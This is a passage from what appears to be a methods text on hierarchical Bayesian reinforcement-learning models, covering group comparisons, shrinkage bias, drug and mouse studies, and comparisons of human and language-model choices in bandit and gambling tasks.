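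Searching this widely can select a misleading model in new ways. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, point out that generated code can score well by using information the agent did not have. For example, index −1 in Python refers to the last item of a list, so an indexing mistake can make the first prediction depend on the final outcome. Their program, DisCo, randomly changes the future data and rejects any model whose earlier predictions change. It also rejects models that read the choice they are meant to predict.

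DisCo then removes parameters that correlate strongly with others or hardly vary between people. In a reversal task with 386 people, its models had a mean BIC of 70.6 on held-out participants, compared with 76.1 for a delta rule with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. Searches that started from the published model did worse (74.5) than those that started from a null model. Removing parameters that hardly vary makes sense for studies of individual differences, but runs of a single language model may hardly differ in a parameter that strongly affects all of them, and DisCo would then delete it.

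## Estimating the difference between two groups

When one model describes two groups reasonably well, a researcher can compare the groups' parameters. Suppose the mean learning rate is about 0.30 for patients and 0.45 for healthy controls, and the posterior of each mean has a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% credible intervals are then 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.35 to 0.55. Because they overlap, a reader might conclude that the groups could easily have the same mean.

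To estimate the difference, the researcher subtracts the patients' mean from the controls' mean in every posterior draw. A draw with 0.28 for patients and 0.47 for controls gives a difference of 0.19. The differences centre on 0.15 with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07, so their 95% interval, 0.01 to 0.29, excludes 0. For the means to be equal, the patients' mean would have to be unusually high and the controls' mean unusually low, which is less likely than either alone. With these standard deviations, the two groups' 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the means are 0.20 apart, but the interval for the difference excludes 0 once they are 0.14 apart.

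If the groups were fitted separately, their draws are independent and the researcher can pair them in any order. If both means come from one fit, the researcher has to subtract one from the other within each draw. This matters most when the same people played twice, because the two means then tend to rise and fall together across draws. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.05, compared with 0.07 if the draws were shuffled, and the interval narrows to 0.05 to 0.25.

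### Putting the difference in the model

The researcher can also make the difference a parameter. On the unbounded scale, with G = 0 for controls and G = 1 for patients:

a_i = μ + δ·G_i + σ·z_i

The posterior of δ then estimates the group difference directly, and the researcher can give δ its own prior. But this coding gives the two groups different priors. If μ and δ both have Normal(0, 1) priors, the prior standard deviation of the group mean is 1.41 for patients and 1 for controls. On the probit scale, this gives a 36% prior probability that the patients' median learning rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for the controls. Coding the groups as −½ and +½ gives both the same prior.

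Using the same Normal(0, 1) prior for two separate group means does little harm. In the example, it would pull each mean only about 2% of the way towards a learning rate of 0.5. But putting all the agents in one group distribution can badly understate the difference between the groups, as Valton and colleagues found.

Groups with separate means can still share a standard deviation σ, and dividing the difference in means δ by σ in each draw gives a posterior for the standardised effect size. Sharing σ is reasonable for patients and controls who vary about equally. It is poorly suited to comparing people with runs of a language model, because the runs usually vary much less.

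The same regression extends to repeated sessions. If V = 1 in a session with a drug and V = 0 in a session without it, then

a_is = μ + γ·G_i + δ·V_s + θ·G_i·V_s + u_i + w_i·V_s

γ is the difference between the groups without the drug, δ is the effect of the drug in controls, and θ is how much larger that effect is in patients. Each person has their own starting level, u_i, and their own deviation from the average drug effect, w_i. If there are several sessions per condition, the model can also include a term for session-to-session variation.

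In *Repeated measure hierarchical reinforcement learning with groups*, a thread on the Stan forum, a student asked how to analyse a study with a drug, an observer and rewards for oneself or someone else. The replies advised testing the hypotheses inside the model, and one included code for a regression like this. They also suggested starting with a simple model and adding one effect at a time. The student had also noticed that hBayesDM treated each person's three blocks of 16 choices per condition as 48 consecutive choices, so the values learned in one block carried over to the next. If each block has new options, the model has to reset the values at the start of each block.

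### A drug trial with two sessions per person

In *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning*, O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues (2025) tested whether atomoxetine, which raises levels of the brain chemical noradrenaline, helps people with Parkinson's disease learn. Nineteen patients did a task twice, at least six days apart, once after 40 mg of the drug and once after a placebo. Twenty-six healthy people did it once for reference. In 48 rounds, participants chose between a shape with a 75% chance of winning 50 pence and one with a 25% chance. In another 48 rounds, they chose between a shape with a 75% chance of losing 50 pence and one with a 25% chance.

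The model gives each patient a value for the placebo session and a shift for the drug session:

β_placebo = 10·Φ(b_i) and β_drug = 10·Φ(b_i + Δ_i), with Δ_i ~ Normal(μ_Δ, σ_Δ)

The learning rate has the same structure, without the factor of 10. O'Callaghan and colleagues fitted the winning and losing rounds separately and subtracted the placebo draws from the drug draws. The table gives posterior medians, with 89% intervals for the difference.

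| Parameter | Placebo | Drug | Difference | Probability of direction | Share in the equivalence region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, winning rounds | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) | 77% | 5.7% |
| α, losing rounds | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.04 (−0.25 to 0.37) | 63% | 10.8% |
| β, winning rounds | 2.66 | 8.69 | 5.36 (1.43 to 8.37) | 96% | 1.4% |
| β, losing rounds | 1.38 | 2.49 | 0.97 (−0.77 to 2.83) | 84% | 9.3% |

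The posterior medians for β in the winning rounds differ by 6.03, but the posterior median of the difference is 5.36. Both are correct, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between the medians when the posteriors are skewed.

The probability of direction is the share of draws that have the more common sign. It ranges from 50%, when positive and negative values are equally likely, to 100%. It is 98% in the example of patients and controls. About 4% of the draws for β in the winning rounds are below 0, so a 95% interval that cuts off 2.5% at each end would include 0, although the reported 89% interval does not.

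The region of practical equivalence is a range of differences too small to matter. O'Callaghan and colleagues set it at 0.1 group standard deviations on either side of 0. They count less than 2.5% of the posterior inside the region as evidence for a difference, and more than 97.5% as evidence that the groups are practically the same. The conclusion can depend on the width of the region. In the example of patients and controls, a region of ±0.01 contains 1.2% of the posterior, which counts as evidence for a difference, and a region of ±0.03 contains 3.9%, which does not.

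Evidence of equivalence is hard to obtain with a region this narrow. Even if two groups had identical means and the researcher knew every agent's parameter exactly, it would take about 1,000 agents per group to put 97.5% of the posterior within 0.1 standard deviations of 0. This is feasible for runs of a language model but rarely for patients. A very imprecise study can also mislead. If the posterior centres on 0 but has a standard deviation of 3.5 group standard deviations, only 2.3% of it is inside the region, which the rule treats as evidence for a difference. The probability of direction would be 50%, so researchers should read the two measures together.

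The evidence that atomoxetine made choices more consistent is suggestive. The way the drug effect was coded probably contributed to the large estimate in the winning rounds. Since μ and μ_Δ both have standard normal priors, the prior probability that the median β exceeds 9 is 18% with the drug and 10% with the placebo. The drug estimate of 8.69 is close to the upper limit of 10.

The behaviour also fits this estimate poorly. Patients chose the better shape in 66% of winning rounds with the drug and 63% with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. They improved more clearly in losing rounds, from 57% to 67%, where the estimated change in β was much smaller. With 48 rounds per condition, a lower α and a higher β can partly offset each other, which may explain why the estimate of β more than tripled in winning rounds while performance hardly changed.

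O'Callaghan and colleagues also calculated how far the estimated pair of α and β was from the pair that performed best in simulations. In the winning rounds, the drug reduced this distance by 5.32 (1.43 to 8.32). This is almost the same as the result for β alone because β ranges from 0 to 10 and α only from 0 to 1, so the distance barely depends on α.

### Symptoms as predictors in the model

Dividing people into patients and controls discards information when symptoms vary continuously. Gagne, Zika and colleagues (2020) instead used symptom scores as predictors in *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*. They asked whether anxious and depressed people adjust their learning rate less when payoffs become changeable. A higher learning rate helps in a changeable environment because recent outcomes are a better guide than old ones.

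Their first experiment analysed 86 people, including 20 with major depression and 12 with generalised anxiety disorder. Each person chose between two shapes, in one version to win money and in another to avoid electric shocks. Each version had two blocks of 90 rounds. In the stable block, one shape had a 75% chance of producing the outcome. In the changeable block, the shape more likely to produce the outcome switched every 20 rounds. A statistical analysis of 128 questionnaire items gave each person three scores, one for what anxiety and depression have in common, one for what is specific to anxiety and one for what is specific to depression.

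The model adds d_i to person i's learning rate on the logit scale in the changeable block and subtracts it in the stable block. The three scores predict d_i:

d_i ~ Normal(m + b_common·C_i + b_anxiety·A_i + b_depression·D_i, s)

The fit estimates the slopes b together with everyone's learning rates, so it accounts for the uncertainty in each d_i. A second experiment repeated the test online with 147 people, who lost points instead of receiving shocks. The table gives posterior means and 95% intervals.

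| Quantity | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average adjustment, m | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.17) |
| Slope for common symptoms | −0.18 (−0.32 to −0.05) | −0.16 (−0.32 to −0.01) |
| Slope for anxiety only | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Slope for depression only | 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.19) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.12) |

With a baseline learning rate of 0.30, the estimates from the first experiment imply that someone one standard deviation below average on the common score has a learning rate of 0.23 in the stable block and 0.38 in the changeable one, while someone one standard deviation above average has 0.30 in both. In both experiments, the association was strongest after outcomes that were better than expected. There was no evidence in either experiment that it depended on whether people were seeking rewards or avoiding punishments.

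The replication is fairly convincing evidence of a link between common symptoms and inflexible learning. The evidence that the link is specific to common symptoms is weaker. Two slopes can be similar even when one interval excludes 0 and the other includes it, so the slopes should be compared by subtracting one from the other. If their posteriors are roughly normal and independent, the slope for common symptoms minus the slope for anxiety is −0.15 (−0.33 to 0.03) in the first experiment and −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.06) in the second. Both intervals include 0. The second experiment also left out the worry questionnaire, and anxiety scores calculated without it correlated at only 0.41 with the full scores.

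### Testing individual estimates afterwards

Researchers often fit a hierarchical model, take the posterior mean or median of each agent's parameter, and run an ordinary t test on these numbers. Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models* that this makes the result look more certain than it is. Shrinkage pulls the estimates towards their group mean, so they vary less than the agents' true values do, and the t test calculates its standard error from this reduced variation.

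If w is the weight on an agent's own data in the shrinkage formula, the standard deviation of the shrunken estimates is √w times the true standard deviation. The table assumes large groups, equally good data for every agent and a separate distribution for each group. Under these conditions, a t statistic computed from the shrunken estimates is too large by a factor of 1/w.

| Weight on the agent's own data (w) | Apparent effect size, as a multiple of the true one | False positives in a test at the 5% level |
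|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 70% |

Boehm and colleagues simulated experiments with two groups of 2 to 30 people and 2 to 30 normally distributed measurements per person. When there were many people and few measurements each, the false-positive rate of the two-step test reached about 30% instead of the intended 5%. With more measurements per person, the excess mostly disappeared.

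Tests can also miss too many real differences. If a researcher compares the groups using a separate estimate for each agent instead of a hierarchical model, measurement noise adds to the apparent variation between agents. False positives stay near 5%, but the test detects fewer real differences. The same happens when a hierarchical model uses one group distribution for all agents and their data are equally good, because shrinkage then reduces the gap between the groups and the variation within them by the same factor. The t statistic is therefore the same as for unshrunken estimates. In the running example, where σ is 0.3 and each agent's standard error is 0.6, a true difference of one standard deviation would appear as 0.45 standard deviations.

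A t test on the estimated group means and standard deviation is not reliable either. In the simulations, it was too strict with few participants, because the priors pulled the group means together. It was too lenient with many participants and few measurements, producing up to four times the intended rate of false positives. Boehm and colleagues recommend including the variable of interest in the hierarchical model.

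When that is impractical, they suggest using plausible values, which means taking one posterior draw of every agent's parameter, calculating the statistic of interest, and repeating this for many draws. The draws vary more than the posterior means, so they preserve the uncertainty about each agent. O'Callaghan and colleagues used this method to relate the drug's effect on pupil size, a rough sign of noradrenaline activity, to its effect on β in the losing rounds. The correlation was 0.39 (0.05 to 0.68) among the 19 patients, but the estimate for patients in general was 0.34 (−0.09 to 0.74). The model that produced the draws did not include pupil size, so these correlations are probably somewhat too low.

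### 120 people and five language models

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the two-step shortcut to compare people with language models. The researchers recruited 360 students, 120 for each of three tasks, and ran GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the same tasks 120 times each. They fitted hierarchical models in Stan, adapted from hBayesDM, then compared the individual estimates using rank tests and Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

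In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the agent must match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. The model tracks how much attention the agent pays to each rule. After a correct match, attention moves towards the rules that could explain the success by a fraction r, the reward sensitivity, which ranges from 0 to 1.

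The mean estimate of r was 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o, and the reported d was −18.9, negative because GPT-4o's value was higher. A d of 0.8 is conventionally large. The means differ by only 0.0023, but d is large because the estimates varied so little within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 for people and less than 0.0001 for GPT-4o. Dividing 0.0023 by a typical spread of about 0.00012 gives about 19.

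The 120 people probably differ more than this in how they respond to feedback. More likely, each person's 64 rounds contained little information about r, so the model shrank nearly all the estimates to the group mean. The rank test then compared, in effect, two numbers, each repeated 120 times. Because every GPT-4o estimate was higher than every person's, the test would give a tiny p-value however small the difference and however uncertain the group means. Subtracting the posterior draws of one group mean from those of the other would have included that uncertainty.

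The gap of 0.0023 could still affect behaviour. Suppose three cards each match the item by a different rule, the agent starts with equal attention to all three rules, and one correct match indicates that the rule is colour. With the people's average choice consistency, the model predicts that an agent will match by colour again 87% of the time if r = 0.9974 and 93% of the time if r = 0.9997. This difference is moderate, as was GPT-4o's advantage in correct matches (d = 0.40). DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower r than people (0.9729, d = 16.1) but made about as many correct matches.

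In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the agent sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses which colour hides a coin and bets on the guess. The model's distortion parameter exaggerates the odds in favour of the more common colour. Li and colleagues allowed values from 0 to 5, and the mean estimates were 4.98 for GPT-4o, 4.99 for o4-mini and 2.93 for people. They concluded that the language models perceive likely events as more likely than they are.

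However, the language models picked the more common colour almost every time, which is the best strategy and requires no distorted perception. With six red boxes, four blue ones and no colour bias, a distortion of 5 predicts red only 88% of the time, so the estimate for an agent that always picks red rises as high as the limit allows. The values near 5 therefore reflect the limit more than perception.

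In their study of the Iowa gambling task, Li and colleagues used the decay rule and reported A as a learning rate, but A is the share of the old expectation that the agent keeps. The mean of A was 0.71 for people, 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1. An outcome from ten rounds earlier therefore has 3% of its original weight for people, 21% for GPT-4o and 80% for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues correctly describe the language models as relying more on accumulated outcomes, but wrongly say that people, rather than the models, weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly. Much of the difference could arise because every prompt listed all of the model's earlier choices and outcomes, while people saw only their latest result and running total.

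Some of the differences in this task are too large for shrinkage alone to explain. Outcome sensitivity, the power to which the model raises each gain or loss, averaged 0.32 for people and 0.95 for GPT-4o. The gap is about five times the standard deviation of people's estimates, which was 0.12. However, it makes choice consistency hard to compare. At these averages, a gain of 100 units counts as about 4 for people and about 80 for GPT-4o, so the same consistency parameter implies far more predictable choices for GPT-4o.

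### Performance without a model

The study's strongest results don't depend on the fitted parameters. The table gives each agent's share of choices from the two profitable decks in the last ten rounds of the Iowa task and the effect sizes for performance in all three tasks. Positive effect sizes mean the language model did better than people.

| Agent | Profitable decks, last ten rounds | Iowa gambling task (d) | Cambridge Gambling Task (d) | Card sorting (d) |
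|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 1.97 | −0.48 | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 95.6% | 2.44 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 2.50 | 1.04 | −0.33 |

These scores come directly from each run, so shrinkage cannot exaggerate them. In rank tests, neither GPT-4o in the Cambridge task nor DeepSeek-R1 in card sorting differed clearly from people. All the other differences had p-values below 0.001.

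The choices also differed in ways the scores do not capture. In the last ten rounds of the Iowa task, people split their choices about evenly between the two profitable decks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the deck with rare, larger penalties 88% of the time, while o4-mini picked the deck with frequent, smaller penalties 80% of the time. The five language models therefore did not differ from people in a common way.

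In the Cambridge task, people bet more as the odds improved, while the language models bet about the same amount whatever the odds. Li and colleagues point out that clinicians see a similar lack of adjustment in addiction and depression. This comparison is misleading for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, because both bet around 90% of their points in every round, close to the 95% that maximises the expected score. GPT-4o's bets were also nearly constant, but generally below 50%. Its bets stayed steady, and it still preferred the deck with rare penalties, when Li and colleagues changed the prompt, the payoffs or the randomness of its output. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o, with ten runs for each variant.

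## Fitting one model to people, animals and language models

Part of the difference Li and colleagues found between people and language models could come from the prompt, which showed the language models more of the past than people saw. Researchers can fit the same equations to any agent that makes choices, but the parameters are comparable only if the agents faced nearly the same task.

### Conditions a fair comparison has to match

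| Condition | How a mismatch changes the estimates |
|---|---|
| Information shown | An agent that also sees what the other options would have paid has no need to explore, so its uncertainty bonus φ means little |
| Memory of past rounds | An agent that forgets old rewards relies on recent ones, which raises α |
| Reward units | β is inversely proportional to the size of the rewards |
| Number of rounds | Short and long records can favour different pairs of α and β |
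| Instructions | An agent that does not know that payoffs change has little reason to return to options it has abandoned |

The number of rounds can change the learning rate fitted to a language model, even if the model uses the same strategy in every game. Suppose the model reads the list of past rewards and averages them for each option. The fifth reward from an option then moves the model's estimate a fifth of the way toward that reward, and the fiftieth moves it a fiftieth of the way. Fitting a delta rule with a constant α would therefore give a fairly high learning rate in ten-round games and a low one in a 300-round game.

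Researchers can match memory between people and language models by showing people the same list of past rounds or by shortening the list in the prompt. Sohail and colleagues limited language models to the last ten rounds. A cutoff only roughly imitates human memory, which fades gradually and unevenly.

Incentives are harder to match. People may play for money and animals for water, while a language model gets only an instruction to earn points.

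### Two groups of six mice

Animals cannot read instructions, so they learn the task from rewards, often over many days. In *The Periaqueductal Gray Selectively Supports Reversal Learning During a Flexible Discrimination Task*, Lichtman, Bergmann and colleagues (2026) trained twelve thirsty mice to tell two odours apart inside a brain scanner. Licking a spout earned a drop of water after one odour and nothing after the other. Training took 8 to 16 sessions, and the mice passed 80% correct by the fourth day. Six of them, picked at random, then did five or six more sessions with the odours swapped, and on average they reached the same standard again within two sessions.

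The model keeps a separate value for licking and for not licking after each odour, and updates the value of the chosen action by the delta rule. The probability of licking is

P(lick) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁(Q_lick − Q_no lick))))

β₁ is the inverse temperature and β₀ is a general bias towards licking. A thirsty mouse may lick after almost any odour. Without β₀, the model could explain this only by a low β₁, as if the mouse had learned little or chose at random.

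Lichtman and colleagues fitted the six mice that experienced the swap separately from the six that did not. The first group had to learn twice, which in effect made its environment more changeable, so the researchers expected a shared distribution to inflate the learning rates of the other six.

This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves only six mice to determine the mean and spread of each group, so the priors matter a lot. The learning rates come from a beta distribution whose two parameters, a₁ and a₂, each have a Normal(0, 5) prior restricted to positive values, which gives each only a 5% chance of exceeding 10. A group of slow learners with a mean α of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would need a₂ to be about 112, which the prior practically rules out. With a₂ at 10, the same mean implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. The model would therefore overstate how much such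 mice differ and shrink their estimates too little. Slow learning is plausible here, since the example mouse that Lichtman and colleagues show needed about 500 trials in each phase.

A different model would use the data better. All twelve mice had the same task until the swap, and the two groups learned it about equally fast, so a model could draw all twelve learning rates for the first phase from one distribution. It could then give the six reversal mice a second learning rate for the later phase, and the difference between each of these mice's two rates would estimate the effect of the reversal directly. Separate fits were probably good enough for Lichtman and colleagues, who mainly wanted the value difference on every trial to compare it with brain activity. During the reversal, the value difference correlated negatively with activity in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved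 in responses to threat.

A mouse's β₁ is hard to compare with a person's β. Reward sensitivity and inverse temperature affect choice only as a product, so a mouse that values water less because it has drunk enough would get a lower β₁ even if its inverse temperature had not changed.

### What σ measures for a language model

For people and mice, σ describes how individuals in a population vary. Fifteen runs of one language model are repeated measurements of a single system, so their σ measures only the variation from random sampling of answers, from any differences in the rewards each run receives, and from any changes the researcher makes to the prompt.

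In Zhang and colleagues' estimates for the four-option task, the standard deviation of β between the 31 people is 0.053. Dividing it by √31 gives 0.0095, close to the reported uncertainty about the group mean, 0.010. Nearly all of that uncertainty therefore comes from differences between people, and only testing more people would reduce it much. For o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, the standard deviation between 15 runs is 0.004. That variation alone would produce an uncertainty of only 0.001, but the uncertainty is 0.005. Most of it comes from the limited information in each run, so longer runs would help about as much as more runs. Either would make the estimate for o3-mini more precise but would provide no information about other language models.

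The effect size depends on which group's σ is used. People's mean β is 0.065 higher than o3-mini's, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations using the human σ and 16 using o3-mini's. The human σ is the better choice because it shows where o3-mini would fall among people.

A researcher who wants a population of language models has to vary the model itself: the developer, the size, the version and the kind of training. Varying the wording of the prompt, the labels of the options and their order would show how far the results depend on these details. The group level then needs an additional layer:

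b_mr ~ Normal(B_m, τ) and B_m ~ Normal(μ, σ)

B_m is the typical value for model m, τ is the variation between its runs, and σ is the variation between models. Zhang and colleagues fitted each language model separately, but their results give a rough idea of the sizes of σ and τ. In the four-option task, the mean β has a standard deviation of 0.030 across the six language models at their higher reasoning settings, while the standard deviation between runs of one model is between 0.001 and 0.006.

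Six models from three companies are a small and unrepresentative sample. Language models also share training text, and developers train some models on the output of others, so even a large collection contains fewer independent agents than models.

### The two tasks of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues used human data from earlier experiments, described in their *Online Appendix*. In the two-option task, 45 people played for a fixed payment of $1.50. The four-option data come from the placebo sessions of a drug study, in which 31 men, mostly university students, played four blocks of 75 rounds. They received €270 plus a bonus of €30 to €50 based on their points.

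The language models were GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. Each did 300 runs of the two-option task and 15 of the four-option task. Zhang and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either to think out loud or to answer without explaining, and they changed the reasoning setting of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it answers.

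People and language models saw the same kind of points, played the same number of rounds, and learned the payoffs of only the options they chose. The memory demands differed, because the prompt listed the language model's earlier choices and rewards. In the last round of the four-option task, that list had 299 entries.

The instructions also differed in ways that could affect the estimates. The prompt told the language model that it was "a real human agent" and should maximise its total reward. The estimates may therefore reflect how the model imitates a person as well as how it would choose without that role. For the four-option task, the prompt described the machines as giving "uncertain rewards over time" but did not say that their average payoffs drift.

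The most complete softmax model has an uncertainty bonus φ and perseveration κ inside the bracket:

P(i) ∝ exp(β(Q_i + φS_i + κC_i))

The Kalman filter that calculates Q and S has fixed settings, so the model does not estimate a learning rate for any agent.

### Reasoning in the two-option task

The table gives the group means from this model. Arrows point from the lower reasoning setting to the higher one. The weight on uncertainty, βφ, is the product of the group means of β and φ. Regret is the average number of points an agent lost by not always choosing the better option.

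| Agent | β | φ | Weight on uncertainty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.436 | 1.08 | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 → 0.291 | −0.26 → 0.11 | −0.05 → 0.03 | 13.5 → 12.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.384 → 0.416 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 0.46 → 1.07 | 11.9 → 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.262 → 0.297 | −0.11 → 1.67 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 11.0 → 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.151 → 0.449 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 0.05 → 0.49 | 19.7 → 15.7 |
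| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.265 → 0.319 | −0.22 → 2.55 | −0.06 → 0.81 | 10.9 → 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.590 | 3.61 | 2.13 | 14.0 |

More reasoning raised both β and φ in all five pairs, meaning that the language models followed the estimated values more consistently and tried uncertain options more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models with reasoning enabled explore about as much as people in this task.

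Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that description closely, with nearly the same β and φ as people. The others fit it less well. DeepSeek-R1's φ is three human standard deviations above the human mean, and GPT-4o-mini hardly sought out uncertain options even when it reasoned.

Reasoning also increased regret in three of the five pairs. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than people, but with reasoning it did much worse than them. In a ten-round game, every exploratory choice gives up points, and few rounds remain to use the information. An agent with more human-like parameters does not necessarily get more human-like results.

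### Reasoning in the four-option task

| Agent | β | φ | Weight on uncertainty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.168 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.094 → 0.044 | −7.98 → −10.46 | −0.75 → −0.46 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| o3-mini | 0.073 → 0.103 | −6.56 → −4.19 | −0.48 → −0.43 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.082 → 0.096 | −6.06 → −2.76 | −0.50 → −0.26 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 → 0.109 | −4.19 → −2.93 | −0.42 → −0.32 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
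| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.137 → 0.092 | −4.42 → −3.46 | −0.61 → −0.32 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.135 | −2.46 | −0.33 | 1,532 |

Every language model had a negative φ, so they all appear to avoid options they have not tried recently. If φ in people follows a normal distribution with the estimated mean and standard deviation, about 15% of people also have a negative φ. Fewer than one in ten thousand people would have a φ as low as DeepSeek-R1's, which was the highest of any language model.

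Reasoning weakened the avoidance of uncertainty in all five pairs, as measured by the weight βφ. GPT-4o-mini's φ became more negative with reasoning, which on its own would indicate more avoidance, but this happened only because its β halved.

More reasoning moved Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini closer to people on uncertainty but further from them on perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last choice. People's perseveration, βκ, is 0.92 in units of log odds. At their lower reasoning settings, Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.90) and o3-mini (0.88) almost matched it. With more reasoning, their values dropped to 0.07 and −0.38, respectively.

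Regret fell in all five pairs, by amounts ranging from about a third to more than a half. Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning lost almost exactly as many points as people did, but its φ had the opposite sign, a difference in strategy that the scores alone don't show.

The lack of information about drift in the prompt could also explain the negative φ. If the language models assumed constant payoffs, their neglect of old options would appear in the fit as avoidance of uncertainty, as it probably did for the UCB algorithm. People did not know the exact pattern of the drift either, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Adding a sentence about changing payoffs to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

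### The ranking of agents depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues also fitted two simpler models to the same data, one with β alone and one with β and φ. The table shows how the estimates of β changed in the four-option task. The last two columns give the typical probability that a model assigned to a choice made by an agent left out of the fit, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

| Agent | β, alone | β, with φ | β, with φ and κ | Typical probability, β alone | Typical probability, all three |
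|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.243 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.243 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.257 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

o3-mini looks less random than people when the fitted model includes only β, but more random when it includes all three terms. Most of the other language models show the same reversal. Of the eleven combinations of language model and reasoning setting, nine had a higher β than people in the simplest fitted model, and none did in the fullest one.

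To see where the difference comes from, suppose an agent values an option it has chosen for many rounds at 65 points, and another it has not tried for a hundred rounds at 50. In both the simplest and the fullest model, o3-mini is more likely than people to stay with the first option. The odds of staying rather than switching to the second are 38 to 1 for o3-mini and 11 to 1 for people in the simplest model, and 63 to 1 and 11 to 1 in the fullest.

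The models explain the staying differently. The simplest model attributes it to the 15-point difference in value, so it needs a high β. The fullest model attributes most of it to avoidance of uncertainty. If φ were 0, its odds for o3-mini would be only 3 to 1.

In the two-option task, the ranking of DeepSeek-R1 and people reversed in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-R1 looked more random than people when the model included only β (0.241 compared with 0.313), and less random when it included all three terms (0.590 compared with 0.436). DeepSeek-R1 often tried the uncertain option, and a model without φ can fit such choices only as noise. In both tasks, the estimate of β absorbed the effect of the omitted term.

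Including φ clearly improves the prediction scores for the language models. The scores rely on a shortcut that often fails when it leaves out whole agents, but the gains are probably too large to be an artefact. The scores for people improved much less, and the evidence that people seek uncertainty also depends on including κ. Without κ, their mean φ is 0.16 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.15, so it could easily be 0. With κ, it is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.17. People often repeat their last choice, which lowers the estimate of φ in a model without κ because the habit looks partly like a dislike of uncertain options. The language models' φ is negative with or without κ.

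### The spread in perseveration

In the appendix's results for the four-option task, σ for κ is between 0.17 and 0.22 for all eleven language model conditions and all three bandit algorithms, although their mean κ ranges from −4.8 to 15.9. This looks odd because real differences between runs are unlikely to be so uniform across such different agents.

The data cannot have determined these values. For Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning, the mean κ has a posterior standard deviation of 2.8. With 15 runs, this implies a standard error of about 11 for each run, so the choices could not distinguish a σ of 0.2 from a σ of 2, and the posterior for σ should resemble the prior. The prior in the appendix is half-Cauchy(0, 1), which has a median of 1 and would give a posterior mean of about 1 or more, but the reported value is 0.20.

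The most likely explanation is that the fitted program used a tighter prior or some other limit on σ. Zhang and colleagues released their Stan programs with the data, so readers can compare the prior in the code with the one in the appendix. The σ for φ in this task is also small for all 14 of these agents (0.08 to 0.31), perhaps for the same reason.

The group means are probably not much affected, because runs of a single language model with one prompt may well be nearly identical. However, the small σ values are not evidence that the runs are nearly identical. Comparing these values with the human σ for κ in this task, 0.27, would also be unreliable, because the same limit may have lowered the human value.

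### Gathering evidence and using it

In a bandit task, each choice both earns a reward and provides information, so a researcher needs a model to separate reward-seeking from information-seeking. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates them through its task design. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, and the agent presses one of the others and sees red or green. After 2 to 15 rounds, the agent has to name the biased button. It does not know how many rounds it will get, and only the final answer counts.

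Bayes' rule gives the best answer. At first, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the agent presses A once and sees red, the probability for A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 38%. A second red from A raises that probability to 52%, while a green on the second press lowers it to 11%, because the biased button rarely turns green.

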